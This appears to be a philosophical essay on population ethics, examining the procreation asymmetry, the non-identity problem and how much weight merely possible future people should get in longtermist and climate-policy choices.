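# How much weight future populations should get if there is no duty to create happy people

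## The asymmetry, the non-identity problem and the terms needed to compare futures

Population ethics studies the morality of choices that affect how many people will live, who they will be and how good their lives will be. Many people believe it would be wrong to have a child whose life was sure to be miserable, but also that nobody has a duty to have a child merely because the child would be happy. If we have no duty to create happy people, how much should possible people in the far future count when we choose between futures?

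Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, cite an estimate of 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species. This assumes ten billion lives a century for a million years. Their main estimate, which gives some weight to space settlement and conscious computer programs, is at least 10²⁴. Almost all of these people are merely possible. If the happiness they would enjoy is a reason to create them, it could outweigh nearly everything else at stake in a choice. If it is not, their number matters far less, though how well or badly they would live may still matter a great deal.

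### Narveson's claim and the asymmetry

Much of the discussion goes back to *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (Narveson, 1967), in which the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson answered a stock objection to utilitarianism, the theory that morality is about promoting happiness. The objection is that utilitarians must have as many children as they can, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson distinguished the direct effects of having a child, which are the child's own happiness or misery, from the indirect effects on everybody else. If a couple knew that their son would bring peace to the world, that would be a good reason to have him, but an indirect one. Narveson argued that direct effects can create a duty not to have a child, but never a duty to have one. He could think of only one case in which having children might be a duty, when the existing population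 would suffer unless it grew, and that reason is also indirect.

Narveson's "Moral Problems of Population" (*The Monist*, 1973) put the thought into a slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." John Broome (2005) quotes it as a statement of the view he calls the intuition of neutrality. Broome explains that, on this view, we count the enjoyment a new person brings to her family and the demands she makes on resources, but give no ethical weight to the goodness of her own life.

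The slogan leaves out miserable people. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, put the two halves together and called the result "the Asymmetry". A clear way of stating it comes from Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, who supposes that creating the extra people would make no difference to anyone who exists independently of the choice. On that supposition:

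- We ought not to create people who are certain to have bad lives.
- We are permitted, but not required, to create people who are certain to have good ones.

The usual motivation for the asymmetry is that a miserable person has a complaint against whoever created her, while a happy person who is never created has no complaint against anyone.

Philosophers' versions of the clause about good lives differ slightly in meaning. In McMahan's version, the fact that a life would be worth living gives no moral reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create it. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, denies that this fact gives any moral reason to create the life. Thomas denies only that there is a requirement to create it, a weaker claim that allows the happiness of possible people to matter in some other way.

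### The total view, with Adam and Eve

The best-known view that conflicts with the asymmetry is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains a greater sum of welfare. Each person's welfare level is a number for how good their whole life is for them. A life above zero is worth living, and a life below zero is not. The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* gives the example of a world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5. Both have a total of 1,000, so the total view ranks them as equally good. On this view, we can improve the world by raising the welfare of people who exist anyway or by adding people with good lives, and a given increase in total welfare counts the same either way.

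Suppose that Adam exists whatever we do, at level 10, and that Eve may exist at +1, at −1 or not at all.

| Option | Adam | Eve | Sum | Total view: compared with no Eve | Asymmetry: compared with no Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Eve | 10 | does not exist | 10 | – | – |
| Eve has a good life | 10 | +1 | 11 | better | permitted, not required |
| Eve has a bad life | 10 | −1 | 9 | worse | ought not to create her |

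On both views, a welfare level of −1 counts against creating Eve. The views differ at +1, where creating her improves the outcome on the total view but is optional on the asymmetry. In the top row, Eve doesn't exist and so has no welfare level, which is different from having a level of zero, even though both add nothing to the sum.

The gap between the views grows with the number of possible people. Thomas gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁶ extra lives. That is ten billion expected lives, more than the roughly eight billion people now alive. If we go by total welfare, that small chance might easily be worth as much as the welfare of everyone living today.

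### Necessary and contingent people

Adam is a necessary person, one who exists whichever of the two options we choose. Eve is a contingent person, one who exists under only one of them. Whether someone is necessary or contingent depends on which options are being compared. Eve is contingent when her parents are deciding whether to have a child, but necessary once she is on the way and they are deciding where to bring her up.

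Someone not yet born is a necessary person if he will exist under either option. Someone who dies early under one option is also a necessary person, because he exists under both, with a shorter and usually worse life under one of them. So if an asteroid killed everyone on Earth, the eight billion people who lost their lives would be necessary people. The asymmetry concerns a separate matter, the absence of all later generations.

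### Requiring and permitting reasons

A requiring reason can make an act obligatory, while a permitting reason can only make an act allowed, typically one that would otherwise be wrong. Thomas takes this distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert, who calls permitting reasons "justifying" reasons. In these terms, Eve's misery at −1 is a requiring reason against creating her, but her happiness at +1 is not a requiring reason for creating her. Thomas's wording of the asymmetry leaves open whether her happiness is a permitting reason.

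The question hardly matters with Eve alone, because there is no reason against creating her at +1 for a permitting reason to overcome. It matters when good lives come together with something bad. Thomas imagines a choice between leaving Adam on his own and adding three people at no cost to him. Eve and Cain would have good lives, and Abel would have a bad one, at −1. Abel's life is a requiring reason against adding them. If the good lives of Eve and Cain give no reasons of any kind, we ought to leave Adam on his own. If they give permitting reasons, adding all three may be allowed, though still not required.

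### The non-identity problem

So far the choice has been whether to add somebody, but most choices with long-run effects also change who the future people are. This creates the non-identity problem. McMahan sets out the reasoning, which he credits to the philosopher Derek Parfit. If a person's mother had conceived at a different time, she would have had a different child. A large social policy slightly affects a great many lives, and so changes when many children are conceived. After several generations, probably nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. Suppose the policy we adopt leaves these later people with lives that are worth living but much poorer than the lives other people would have had under the alternative. They cannot complain that we made them worse off, since under the alternative they would never have existed. It is then hard to say why the policy was wrong,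 if it was. The same problem can arise within one family. McMahan describes a woman with a temporary condition that would cause any child she conceived now to be handicapped. If she waits, she will have a healthier child, but a different one.

The problem is most serious for person-affecting views, which hold that moral reasons depend on what is better or worse for particular people. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit contrasts an "impersonal" principle, that we ought to increase happiness, with a person-affecting one, that it is better to do what affects people for the better. An impersonal principle such as the total view avoids the problem in McMahan's case because the healthier child adds more to total happiness. Person-affecting views are often attempts to explain the asymmetry, but they are distinct from it. McMahan points out that if conceiving a child affects that child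 neither for better nor for worse, the resulting theory supports the asymmetry's claim about good lives but not its claim about bad ones.

Nearly everyone living several centuries from now is therefore a contingent rather than a necessary person in a choice between major policies. This is true whether the policies differ in how many people will live or only in how well they will live.

### Which outcome is better, and what we ought to choose

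The last two columns of the table concern different questions. The total view is a claim about which outcome is better. It implies something about what we ought to do only if we add a premise, such as that we ought always to choose the best available outcome. The asymmetry, in Thomas's wording, is a claim about what we ought to choose, and it doesn't by itself settle whether a world with a happy Eve is better than one without her. A person could accept both the total view and the asymmetry by rejecting the added premise.

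Narveson's own views show why claims about value should be kept apart from claims about duty. In 1967 he denied that a universe containing people would in itself be morally better than an empty one, at least on utilitarian grounds, and treated a preference for the populated universe as a matter of taste. Decades later, having abandoned utilitarianism, he wrote in *Population and Having Children Now* that the happiness a child would have is "of course" a good reason to have the child, since the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing. He still holds that nobody is obliged to have children for that reason. Other writers state the asymmetry itself in terms of value. *Adding Happy People* (Pummer 2016) describes it as the claim that adding miserable people is bad while adding happy people is not good. Someone could reject that claim and still think that having children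 is optional.

Anyone who accepts the asymmetry must also avoid reading "permitted either way" as "equally good". Compare three options: no Eve, Eve at +1, and Eve at +5, with Adam at 10 throughout. The asymmetry permits either choice between no Eve and Eve at +1, and between no Eve and Eve at +5. If that meant the outcomes were equally good, Eve at +1 and Eve at +5 would each be exactly as good as no Eve, and so as good as each other. But Eve at +5 is better than Eve at +1, because it is better for Eve and no worse for Adam. Thomas notes a related difficulty, that under the asymmetry "ought to choose A over B" does not seem to be transitive. In his talk, he deals with this by considering only choices between two options.

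### The asymmetry and the view that only people now alive count

The asymmetry is also weaker than the view that only people now alive count. On that view, a person born next year has no weight in today's decisions, even if he will be born whatever we decide. Under the asymmetry, he is a necessary person, and what happens to him counts in the ordinary way. We also can't ignore misery in the distant future, because the asymmetry's clause about bad lives has no time limit. Thomas introduces the idea by granting that we may well have an obligation to improve the lives of present and future people, and asking whether we have a similar obligation to increase the number of future people.

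The asymmetry is different from discounting, which gives welfare less weight the later it occurs. A discount rate reduces the weight of a miserable life in the year 3000 just as much as that of a happy one, while the asymmetry treats the two lives differently whatever the date. Thomas describes exponential discounting of future generations' welfare as popular among economists and unpopular among philosophers.

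### Longtermism and two ways of affecting the far future

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) defines longtermism as roughly the view that making the long-term future go better, over thousands or even millions of years, is among the most important moral tasks we now face. Greaves and MacAskill defend a more demanding thesis, strong longtermism, on which the impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. They count everything from about a century after the decision as "far". They also distinguish an axiological version of the thesis, about the value of our options, from a deontic version, about what we ought to do. This is again the distinction between "better" and "ought to choose".

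Neither definition specifies how to influence the future. Extinction risk reduction makes it more likely that future people exist at all. Greaves and MacAskill's examples include tracking asteroids and preparing for pandemics. Trajectory change mainly improves the lives in a long future rather than changing how many there are. Their main example of this is the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. If such a system, or a dictator who controlled one, came to dominate a large and lasting civilisation, the population would be vast whatever the system's goals, but those goals would strongly affect how well people's lives went.

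Safer AI might prevent both extinction and a bad future for a large population, but the asymmetry bears on these two benefits differently. Beyond the lives of people who exist anyway, the benefit of reducing extinction risk consists largely of good lives that would otherwise be absent, and the asymmetry and the total view disagree about creating such lives. Trajectory change mostly replaces some contingent people with others who are better off, so a view's implications for it depend a good deal on how the view handles non-identity.

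The nine cases below begin with one possible child and end with choices about extinction, superintelligence, digital minds and how to divide a budget. Each case specifies who would exist under each option and how well they would live, so that we can compare what the main views imply about which option is better and which we ought to choose.

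## Creating one happy person or one miserable person

Suppose, in the case of Adam and Eve, that creating Eve would affect no one else. The asymmetry implies that creating her at +1 is optional, and this is the implication that matters most for the long-run future. If Eve's happiness gives us no reason to create her, it is hard to see how the happiness of 10²⁴ people like her could give us a reason to create them. But if it gives us even a slight reason, 10²⁴ such reasons may add up to a very strong one.

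Frick challenges anyone who accepts the asymmetry to explain two things. The first is why we have reason to benefit people who exist, for instance by saving their lives, but no reason to benefit Eve by giving her a life worth living. The second is why the badness of her life at −1 is a reason against creating her, while the goodness of her life at +1 is not a reason in favour. The ordinary view that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them doesn't help much because, as Frick points out, our reasons against creating a miserable person seem just as weighty as our reasons against making an existing person miserable. Our reasons to benefit people, however, seem to disappear when the benefit would be existence itself.

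The non-identity problem provides a further test. Frick notes that almost everyone thinks a woman choosing between two possible children has a strong reason to have the happier one. That reason is hard to explain under a justification that makes the happiness of possible people irrelevant.

### Nobody loses by never existing

Narveson himself argued that leaving Eve uncreated makes nobody worse off. Making someone worse off means leaving her in a worse condition than she would otherwise have been in, and a person who never exists isn't in any condition. If duties concern only how our actions make people better or worse off, there can be no duty to create her.

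The same reasoning, though, would also remove the duty not to create Eve at −1. To avoid this, McMahan suggested in 1981 that we drop the comparison with never existing. A life at −1 is bad for Eve because the bad things in it outweigh the good ones. But then a life at +1 is good for her in the same sense, and we still have to explain why only the bad life gives us a reason.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to settle this by proposing that whether an act is obligatory depends only on the welfare of the people who would exist if we did not perform it. A happy Eve would not exist if we did not create her, so her happiness can't make creating her obligatory. A miserable Eve would exist if we did not refrain from creating her, so her misery can make refraining obligatory. Bennett accused his opponents of deploring situations in which some happiness lacks a person. McMahan replied that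 when we applaud a couple's decision not to have a miserable child, we welcome a situation in which some misery lacks a person. It is unclear why misery that belongs to nobody should matter if happiness that belongs to nobody can't.

A defender could answer that the two comparisons differ. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel examines the view that a miserable life is worse for a person than not existing, while a happy life is not better for her than not existing. He starts from an asymmetry about early death and generalises it, using the idea of conditional goods. If he is right, Eve can lose by existing but can't gain by it. He aims only to explain how the view could possibly be true.

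Christopher Belshaw explains the difference by claiming that there is always a reason to prevent suffering, but no reason to produce pleasure unless somebody desires it, and an uncreated Eve desires nothing. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, objects that this goes much too far. Suppose a woman's medical condition means that any child she conceives now will have almost no sense of smell, and so will enjoy food less. Six weeks of medication would cure her, and she would then have a different child with a normal sense of smell. Most of us think she should wait, but on Belshaw's view she has no reason to, because the only difference is some extra good in the life of a child who doesn't exist. Belshaw also accepts that an infant's undesired pleasures can't offset its pains, so that if we thought only of the infant we ought to end its life. McMahan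 finds no argument in Belshaw for such a large difference between the reasons that pleasure and suffering give us.

### A miserable person can complain

McMahan noticed that Narveson often relied on a different thought, that an act can't be wrong unless there is some actual person for whom it is worse. This suggests a more promising argument:

1. Other things being equal, an act is wrong only if somebody who exists at some time has a complaint against it.
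2. If we create Eve at −1, she will exist and can complain that her life is bad.
3. If we don't create Eve at +1, she never exists and so never complains.
4. If we do create her at +1, she has nothing to complain about.

If we also assume that Eve's complaint at −1 is enough to make creating her wrong, these steps imply both halves of the asymmetry, and also that it is permissible to have a happy child.

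A critic will ask why complaints should count when gratitude does not, since a happy Eve might be grateful. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, observes that complaint theories trace the asymmetry about creating people to a second asymmetry, between complaints and gratefulness. Defenders can reply that they did not invent this second asymmetry just for this case, because avoiding reasonable complaints is the basic aim of morality in general. I don't think a supporter of the total view has to accept that picture of morality, but it is respectable.

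The non-identity problem is harder for complaint theorists. A person who will live thirty happy years has no complaint, even if we could have created someone else who would have lived happily to seventy. Aaron notes that the complaint theorists Joe Horton and McDermott concede that their theories can't explain why we should prefer the longer life.

Counting only actual people's complaints also creates a puzzle. Frick describes a choice between creating J, who would live in agony for 25 years, and K, who would live in agony for 50. If we create J, we act wrongly, because J can complain and K never exists. If we create K, we act wrongly for the same reason. Whichever we choose, we ought to have chosen the other, although creating J is plainly the lesser evil. Theories that make an act's permissibility depend on whether we perform it face a further problem. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) argue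 in *The parent trap* that, on every such theory in the literature, the presence of impermissible options can create a requirement to have happy children, even at the expense of the parent's own welfare.

More recent theories specify which complaints are decisive when there are several options. In *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, Thornley tests Horton's theory and one by Abelard Podgorski on two cases.

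| Theory under test | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horton's | Amy 1 | Amy 49, Bobby 49 | Bobby 100 |
| Podgorski's | Amy 100 | Amy 0, Bobby 2 | Bobby 1 |

On Horton's theory, Bobby can reasonably object to living at 49 when he could have lived at 100, since nobody could object to the option that gives him 100. That makes it wrong to give Amy and Bobby 49 each. Yet it is permissible to create Amy alone at 1, because the only option better for her is 49 each, which Bobby's objection rules out. Horton defends a similar verdict with a simpler choice between creating nobody, Amy at 1 and Amy at 100. Creating nobody is permissible and creating Amy at 1 is wrong, even though this is worse for no one than creating nobody. So we can't assume that an option is permissible whenever it is worse for no one than a permissible one. Thornley answers that giving up this principle doesn't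 make the verdict about 49 any easier to believe.

On Podgorski's view, the happiness of new people can offset other people's complaints. Suppose we can only create Amy alone at 100 or the pair, with Amy at 0 and Bobby at 2. Amy's complaint of 100 against the pair far exceeds Bobby's offsetting 2, so we must choose Amy alone. Now suppose we could also create Bobby alone at 1. Podgorski rules out an option only if some other option defeats both it and everything it defeats. The pair defeats Bobby alone, because Bobby is slightly better off in the pair. Amy alone defeats the pair but not Bobby alone, since neither person has a complaint when we compare those two options. So it becomes permissible to give Amy 0 instead of 100, merely because we could have created Bobby alone with a slightly worse life.

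None of this affects the choice between creating Eve and creating nobody, which complaint theories handle well. But choices about large populations nearly always involve more than two options. Some philosophers also think complaints count in favour of extinction, since a long future would contain some miserable people.

### Reasons that are conditional on existence

Frick thinks that most alternatives to the total view make the same mistake. They restrict whose welfare matters, for example to people now alive or to necessary people, but keep the total view's assumption that welfare is something to promote. His own proposal, restated in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), starts from an analogy with promises. We have a reason not to make a promise that we won't be able to keep, but no reason to make one just because we would keep it. Our reason to keep a promise depends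 on having made it. Similarly, he argues, our reasons to give people good lives depend on their existing.

To get the asymmetry from this, he has to state the conditional reason carefully. We have a reason to make this true: *if we create a person, her life is at least worth living.* We can comply by creating nobody or by creating somebody with a good life, and the reason favours neither. If Eve's life would be at −1 whatever we did, we can comply only by not creating her. The "if" has to be part of what we have reason to make true, because a reason that arose only once we had created Eve would come too late to count against creating her.

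Frick uses mountaineering to extend the idea. Lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is not a reason to climb it. A climber who is going anyway, though, has a reason to take the better of two adequate masks. Likewise, a pregnant woman has a reason to give her child a very happy life rather than a moderately happy one. Frick then adds a principle for choices between different possible children. If we are going to create one of them, we have a reason to create the one whose life would go better, but this is not a reason to create either child rather than none. He hopes this principle will solve the non-identity problem while keeping the asymmetry.

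Frick admits that his notion of a standard that we can pass or fail is asymmetrical from the start, so he can't simply appeal to it to show that reasons of welfare work like this. He argues separately that people's welfare matters because people matter, and that a person matters because of properties such as having a good of her own and being able to choose ends. If Eve never exists, she has no properties, so there is nobody whose moral status could make her missing happiness a matter of concern.

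*The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* (Aaron 2022) makes three objections, and I find the first two persuasive. The first is that promising differs from procreation on the point in dispute. If you are going to bring your friend cookies anyway, promising to do so usually adds nothing good, while breaking a promise does some harm. So someone who thinks we should always promote the good and prevent the bad can agree with everything Frick says about promises. A happy life, by contrast, is good for the person who lives it. A defender might reply that Eve's life is good for Eve without adding to the overall good. But this restates the asymmetry as a claim about value, so it won't persuade anyone who already doubts the asymmetry.

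His second objection concerns acting for a person's sake. If this only means acting because of what would be good or bad for her, then we can create a happy Eve for her sake. If it instead requires a person who actually exists, then we can't refrain from creating a miserable Eve for her sake. The form of a conditional reason doesn't settle the matter, because we could just as well posit a reason to make it *false* that if we create a person, we don't make her happy. We could comply with that reason only by creating somebody and making her happy. *Against Conditional Beneficence* makes the related charge that Frick conflates reasons directed at individuals with reasons that are conditional on their existence.

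Aaron's third objection is that the principle about choosing the happier child has no independent support. He imagines hiring one of two graphic designers, who would receive $4,000 and $5,000 after tax. Both fees are clearly adequate. Both designers would buy the same computer, which costs $2,000 in the first one's country and $3,000 in the second's, so each would have $2,000 left. If it were important in itself to satisfy a claim more fully, we should hire the second. In Aaron's experience, people think it doesn't matter which one we hire. The example is a little contrived, and Frick could deny that the higher fee satisfies the claim any more fully, in which case Aaron would need another example.

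Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise Frick's account but consider it more plausible than earlier ones. That seems fair, since the account fits our judgments about Eve and the two children better than complaint theories do. It is less successful at persuading someone who doesn't already share those judgments.

Aaron's 2023 paper proposes a replacement, on which we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad for people and none to promote what is good for them, but "bad" includes falling short of what a human life could be. A person who dies at thirty falls further short than one who dies at seventy, so we should create the second rather than the first. A theory of this kind has to explain why we may have children at all, since every life contains some pain and some unfulfilled potential. Aaron's *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population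 Ethics'* (2022) describes the usual answer, which is that the good things in a life can weaken the reasons against creating it without being reasons to create it. In the terms introduced earlier, they would give permitting reasons but not requiring ones.

### The sequence argument

Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, approaches Eve's case indirectly, through three premises about pressing buttons:

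- *Generative Improvement.* We should press a button that benefits an existing person and creates a happy one, even if we will later be able to press the button described next.
- *Modification Improvement.* Having pressed the first button, we should press a second, which cancels the existing person's benefit and gives the new person, who is now certain to exist, a benefit many times larger.
- *Sequential Desirability.* If we should press a series of buttons in order, we should also press a single button that has the same effects.

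His example involves a seventy-year-old stranger.

| Buttons pressed | Stranger | New person |
|---|---|---|
| None | no extra time | does not exist |
| First only | one extra year | lives happily to 70 |
| First and second | no extra time | lives happily to 90 |

Pressing both buttons leaves the stranger as he was and adds a happy person. By Sequential Desirability, we should also press a single button that only creates her.

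Adelstein argues that we have some reason to create happy people, not that we are obliged to. This conclusion contradicts Frick's claim that there is no such reason, but someone who holds only that creating happy people is permitted and not required could accept it.

Sequential Desirability looks hard for Frick to deny. Without it, we might have to press two buttons by hand but refuse to lower a paperclip that would press both. Modification Improvement is also hard to deny. The new person is certain to exist by the time it applies, so extra years for her are an ordinary benefit, and few people would give a stranger one extra year rather than give their own child twenty.

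That leaves Generative Improvement. A defender might say that a world with an extra happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as one without her, and that adding a small benefit to a stranger doesn't make it better. Adelstein replies that we can make the benefit as large as we like, for instance seventy extra years for the existing person, followed by a second button that replaces those years with three hundred for the new person. The defender could escape this by putting a limit on how well a life can go, though few will want to rely on numbers like the following. Suppose the limit is 100,000 units, creating a person is worthwhile only if existing people gain 50,000, and we should redirect a benefit only if it becomes four times as large. The new person would then have to gain 200,000 units, which is more than the limit allows.

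A better response, which Adelstein calls perhaps the most promising, is to look ahead. If I know that I will press the second button, I know that pressing the first will end with a new happy person and nothing for the stranger. The asymmetry permits me to bring that about but doesn't require it. So I have no decisive reason to press the first button, although I would have one if the second didn't exist. Adelstein thinks this is irrational. He imagines someone about to press a button that will create a child and benefit a stranger. Someone else offers to replace the stranger's benefit with one twenty million times as large for the child. The first person agrees that it is a good offer, and for that reason decides not to have the child. The same reasoning might also require us to prefer a button that gives benefits of 8 to one that gives benefits of 10, just because the button that gives 8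 has no second button after it.

These are real drawbacks, but a defender of the asymmetry has already accepted something like them. If we may create nobody or create Eve at +5, but may not create her at +1 when +5 is available, then what we ought to do depends on the whole set of options. The three outcomes in Adelstein's example show a similar pattern. I think the argument makes the asymmetry harder to accept but doesn't refute it. The argument is stronger when restated in terms of value. If the first press improves the world, the second improves it again and "better than" is transitive, then a world with an extra happy person is better. Somebody who accepts the asymmetry only as a claim about choice can agree, but must then deny that making the world better always gives us a reason to act.

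Adelstein also uses the method to argue that the reason is strong. The argument starts with a person whose life would contain 50 units of good and 49.9 of suffering. If it is worth creating her, and worth her parent taking on 39 units of suffering to spare her 40, then it is worth creating her with 9.9 units of suffering even though her parent takes on 39. Repeated often enough, such steps lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion excellent ones. Adelstein is willing to accept this. Someone who isn't can treat it as a reason to doubt the stronger premises, but must still answer the original argument.

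### What people say when asked

Several philosophers find the asymmetry so intuitive that they take it as a fixed point and look for a theory to fit it, so it matters whether other people share the intuition. The economist Dean Spears tested this in experiments published in 2020, which Aaron's reply describes in detail. Participants read about the parents of a happy family with two children, who saw reasons both for and against having another child. They then classified possible facts as ethical reasons for having the child, ethical reasons against, or ethically irrelevant. Two of the facts were that the child would have an especially good and happy life and that it would have an especially bad one.

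In two versions of the study, with 232 and 186 participants, 74.1% and 74.7% counted the good life as a reason to create the person and the bad life as a reason not to. Only 12.5% and 15.1% fit the asymmetry by counting the bad life as a reason not to create the person and the good life as irrelevant. Two further studies, with 239 and 264 participants, asked about quality of life on a scale from 0 to 10. Support for having the child rose with quality of life, but Aaron estimates from Spears's graphs that even at 10, no more than about 47% counted the child's quality of life as a reason to have the child.

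Aaron argues that the experiments don't measure what Spears intended. A happy child might be a joy to her parents and siblings. In one study, Spears told participants to assume that everyone else would be equally well off either way. This made no difference to the answers, but Spears tried it only with the 0-to-10 question, where support was already lower. Learning that the child would be happy also removes the couple's worry that she might be seriously ill. Her happiness might outweigh other concerns, such as having less time for the older children, without being a reason to create her. With only three answers to choose from, a participant who had any of these things in mind would probably have picked "reason in favour". The studies also didn't separate out religious reasons for having children.

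These problems mostly inflate one answer, so we shouldn't conclude that three-quarters of people reject the asymmetry. Still, only about one participant in seven or eight gave the answers that match it, which makes it harder to call the asymmetry common sense. The question was about reasons, so the results don't show whether people think there is a *duty* to have happy children. A participant could answer "reason in favour" and still think that having the child is optional.

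Philosophers' intuitions vary with the example. Adelstein quotes a case of Pummer's in which pushing a button would create billions of happy people on Eden-like planets without making anyone worse off. Pummer thought it would be wrong not to push it, though he has since come to defend the asymmetry. Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, argues that the asymmetry loses its intuitive appeal on reflection. On the other side, Frick cites Broome's observation that when we decide what road safety is worth, we routinely ignore the welfare of all the future descendants of the people we save, even though it is usually much greater than those people's own. This suggests that many of us don't treat extra happy people as a benefit in practice, although we may never have thought about it.

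### Weaker reasons to create good lives

McMahan rejects the asymmetry's claim about good lives. In his 2024 article he says that we do have a moral reason to create people who would be well off, but a weaker one than the corresponding reason not to create people who would be badly off. For goods and harms of the same size, he ranks our reasons from strongest to weakest:

1. not to harm people who exist independently of our choice;
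2. not to create people with bad lives;
3. to benefit people who exist independently of our choice;
4. to create people with good lives.

He thinks the reason against creating bad lives is nearly as strong as the reason against ordinary harm. The reason to create good lives is stronger the better those lives would be, so the view implies, without any special principle, that we should have the happier of two possible children.

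McMahan acknowledges difficulties with his view. Most people think we have a stronger reason to create a happier child in place of a less happy one than to create a happy child in place of nobody. His view seems to imply the reverse, because creating Eve at +5 adds 5 if the alternative is nobody, but only 4 if the alternative is another child at +1. A more serious worry is the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose bad things count double. A life with 10 units of good and 9 of bad is worth living but comes out at −8, while a life with 10 units of bad and no good comes out at −20. We would then have more reason to avoid creating three people of the first kind than one of the second, even though only the second has a life not worth living. McMahan believes he can show that his view doesn't lead to this.

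Others deny that Eve's happiness gives us any requiring reason. Earl (2017) argues in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* that if it did, people would sometimes violate an obligation merely by not having children. They might also have to create a new person instead of preventing an existing person's suffering. And conscientious people would have to consider their possible child's happiness every time they refrained from conceiving, which hardly anyone does. These objections are weaker if the reason makes having a child admirable but never obligatory, which Earl's version of the asymmetry allows.

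Even a weak requiring reason to create happy people matters greatly for long-run futures. If we gave a good life we might create only a thousandth of the weight of a similar benefit to someone who exists anyway, the 10²⁴ possible future lives would still count as 10²¹, which is more than a hundred billion times the number of people now alive. To stop such numbers from dominating, a defender of the weaker view would have to make the discount far steeper, deny that the reasons add up across people, or say that they only permit us to create happy people and never require it.

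## Climate policies that change how many people will live

Prospective parents can treat having a happy child as optional without ranking outcomes, but governments choosing a climate policy usually want a ranking, because they have to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against deaths over the coming centuries. The asymmetry can help them only if we can restate it as a claim about which outcomes are better.

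Broome's *Climate Change and Population Ethics* cites an estimate that climate change will be killing about 7 million people a year by 2100 if emissions continue on a pessimistic path, or about 1.5 million with moderately strenuous efforts to cut emissions. Climate change will also affect how many people ever live. A young person who dies in a flood will have no descendants, and mass migration will change how many children people have. Broome expects the effect on population to be large, but he doesn't predict whether it will be an increase or a decrease. Nothing seems to return a population to its old path after a disturbance, so a few extra people now mean some extra people in every later generation.

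Analysts of climate policies usually leave out the effect on how many people will live. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, argues that only the intuition of neutrality could justify this omission. The same goes for changes to taxes, education and social security, which affect how many children people have.

### Why "neutral" can't mean "equally good"

Each pair gives Adam's welfare level first and Eve's second. As with Eve at +1 and +5, adding her at 2 and adding her at 5 can't both be exactly as good as not adding her. If they were, (10, 2) and (10, 5) would be equally good, but (10, 5) is better.

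Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, use the same argument against the asymmetry itself, assuming that any two populations can be fully compared. But they state the asymmetry as a claim about moral reasons. The contradiction arises only if two outcomes must be equally good when we have no moral reason to add people and no moral reason not to.

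Broome therefore looks for another meaning of "neutral". Philosophers call two options incommensurate when neither is better than the other but they aren't equally good. Broome's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French forces. If (10, none) is incommensurate with both (10, 2) and (10, 5), the contradiction disappears, because two options can each be incommensurate with a third even when one is better than the other.

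This gives us a *neutral range* of welfare levels, at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Broome allows the range to have an upper limit, since some people think that adding an extremely happy person is good. If the asymmetry is restated as a claim about value, its neutral range starts at zero and has no upper limit.

### Greedy neutrality

Suppose a policy harms Adam slightly and also leads to Eve's birth, with the result (9, 5). Intuitively this is worse than (10, none), because Adam has lost something and Eve's existence is neutral. But we can't fit that judgment into a ranking:

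1. (9, 5) is better than (10, 2), because Eve gains 3 and Adam loses only 1.
2. So if (10, none) were better than (9, 5), it would also be better than (10, 2).
3. But 2 is in the neutral range, so (10, none) is not better than (10, 2).
4. Therefore (10, none) is not better than (9, 5).

We can accept step 1 without accepting the total view. It also appeals to egalitarians, since the worse-off person does better in (9, 5). People who hold person-affecting views can't easily dismiss Eve's gain either, because she exists in both outcomes in step 1.

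Benefits disappear in the same way. The outcome (11, 2) is not better than (10, none), even though Adam gains 1 and Eve exists at a neutral level. Since (10, 5) is better than (11, 2), if (11, 2) were better than (10, none), then (10, 5) would also be better than (10, none), which contradicts neutrality. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can stop good or bad changes that happen alongside it from making the outcome better or worse. We therefore can't set Eve's existence aside and judge the policy by its effect on Adam, as we wanted to.

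The problem grows with the number of people. Suppose that climate change cuts short 100 million lives, with a loss of 25 units of welfare each, or 2.5 billion in all. Over the following centuries, it also leads to the birth of an extra billion people at welfare level 50. Adding these people at the bottom of the neutral range would not make the outcome worse, and raising them from there to 50 is a benefit. If we simply add up gains and losses, this benefit outweighs the loss to other people when 50 is far enough above the bottom of the range.

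| Neutral range | Largest loss that the extra billion can cancel | Is the outcome worse overall? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 upwards | 50 billion | no |
| 40 to 60 | 10 billion | no |
| 49 to 51 | 1 billion | yes |

A fall in population can also cancel a harm, depending on the distance to the top of the range. On the asymmetry, the range has no top. Compare (10, 5) with (0, none), where Adam loses everything and Eve is never born. Suppose a large enough gain for Eve could make up for Adam's loss, so that some outcome such as (0, 20) is better than (10, 5). If (10, 5) were better than (0, none), then (0, 20) would be too, which neutrality rules out. So (10, 5) is not better than (0, none), and the same argument applies however much Adam loses. One missing happy person can therefore cancel a loss of any size to people who exist anyway.

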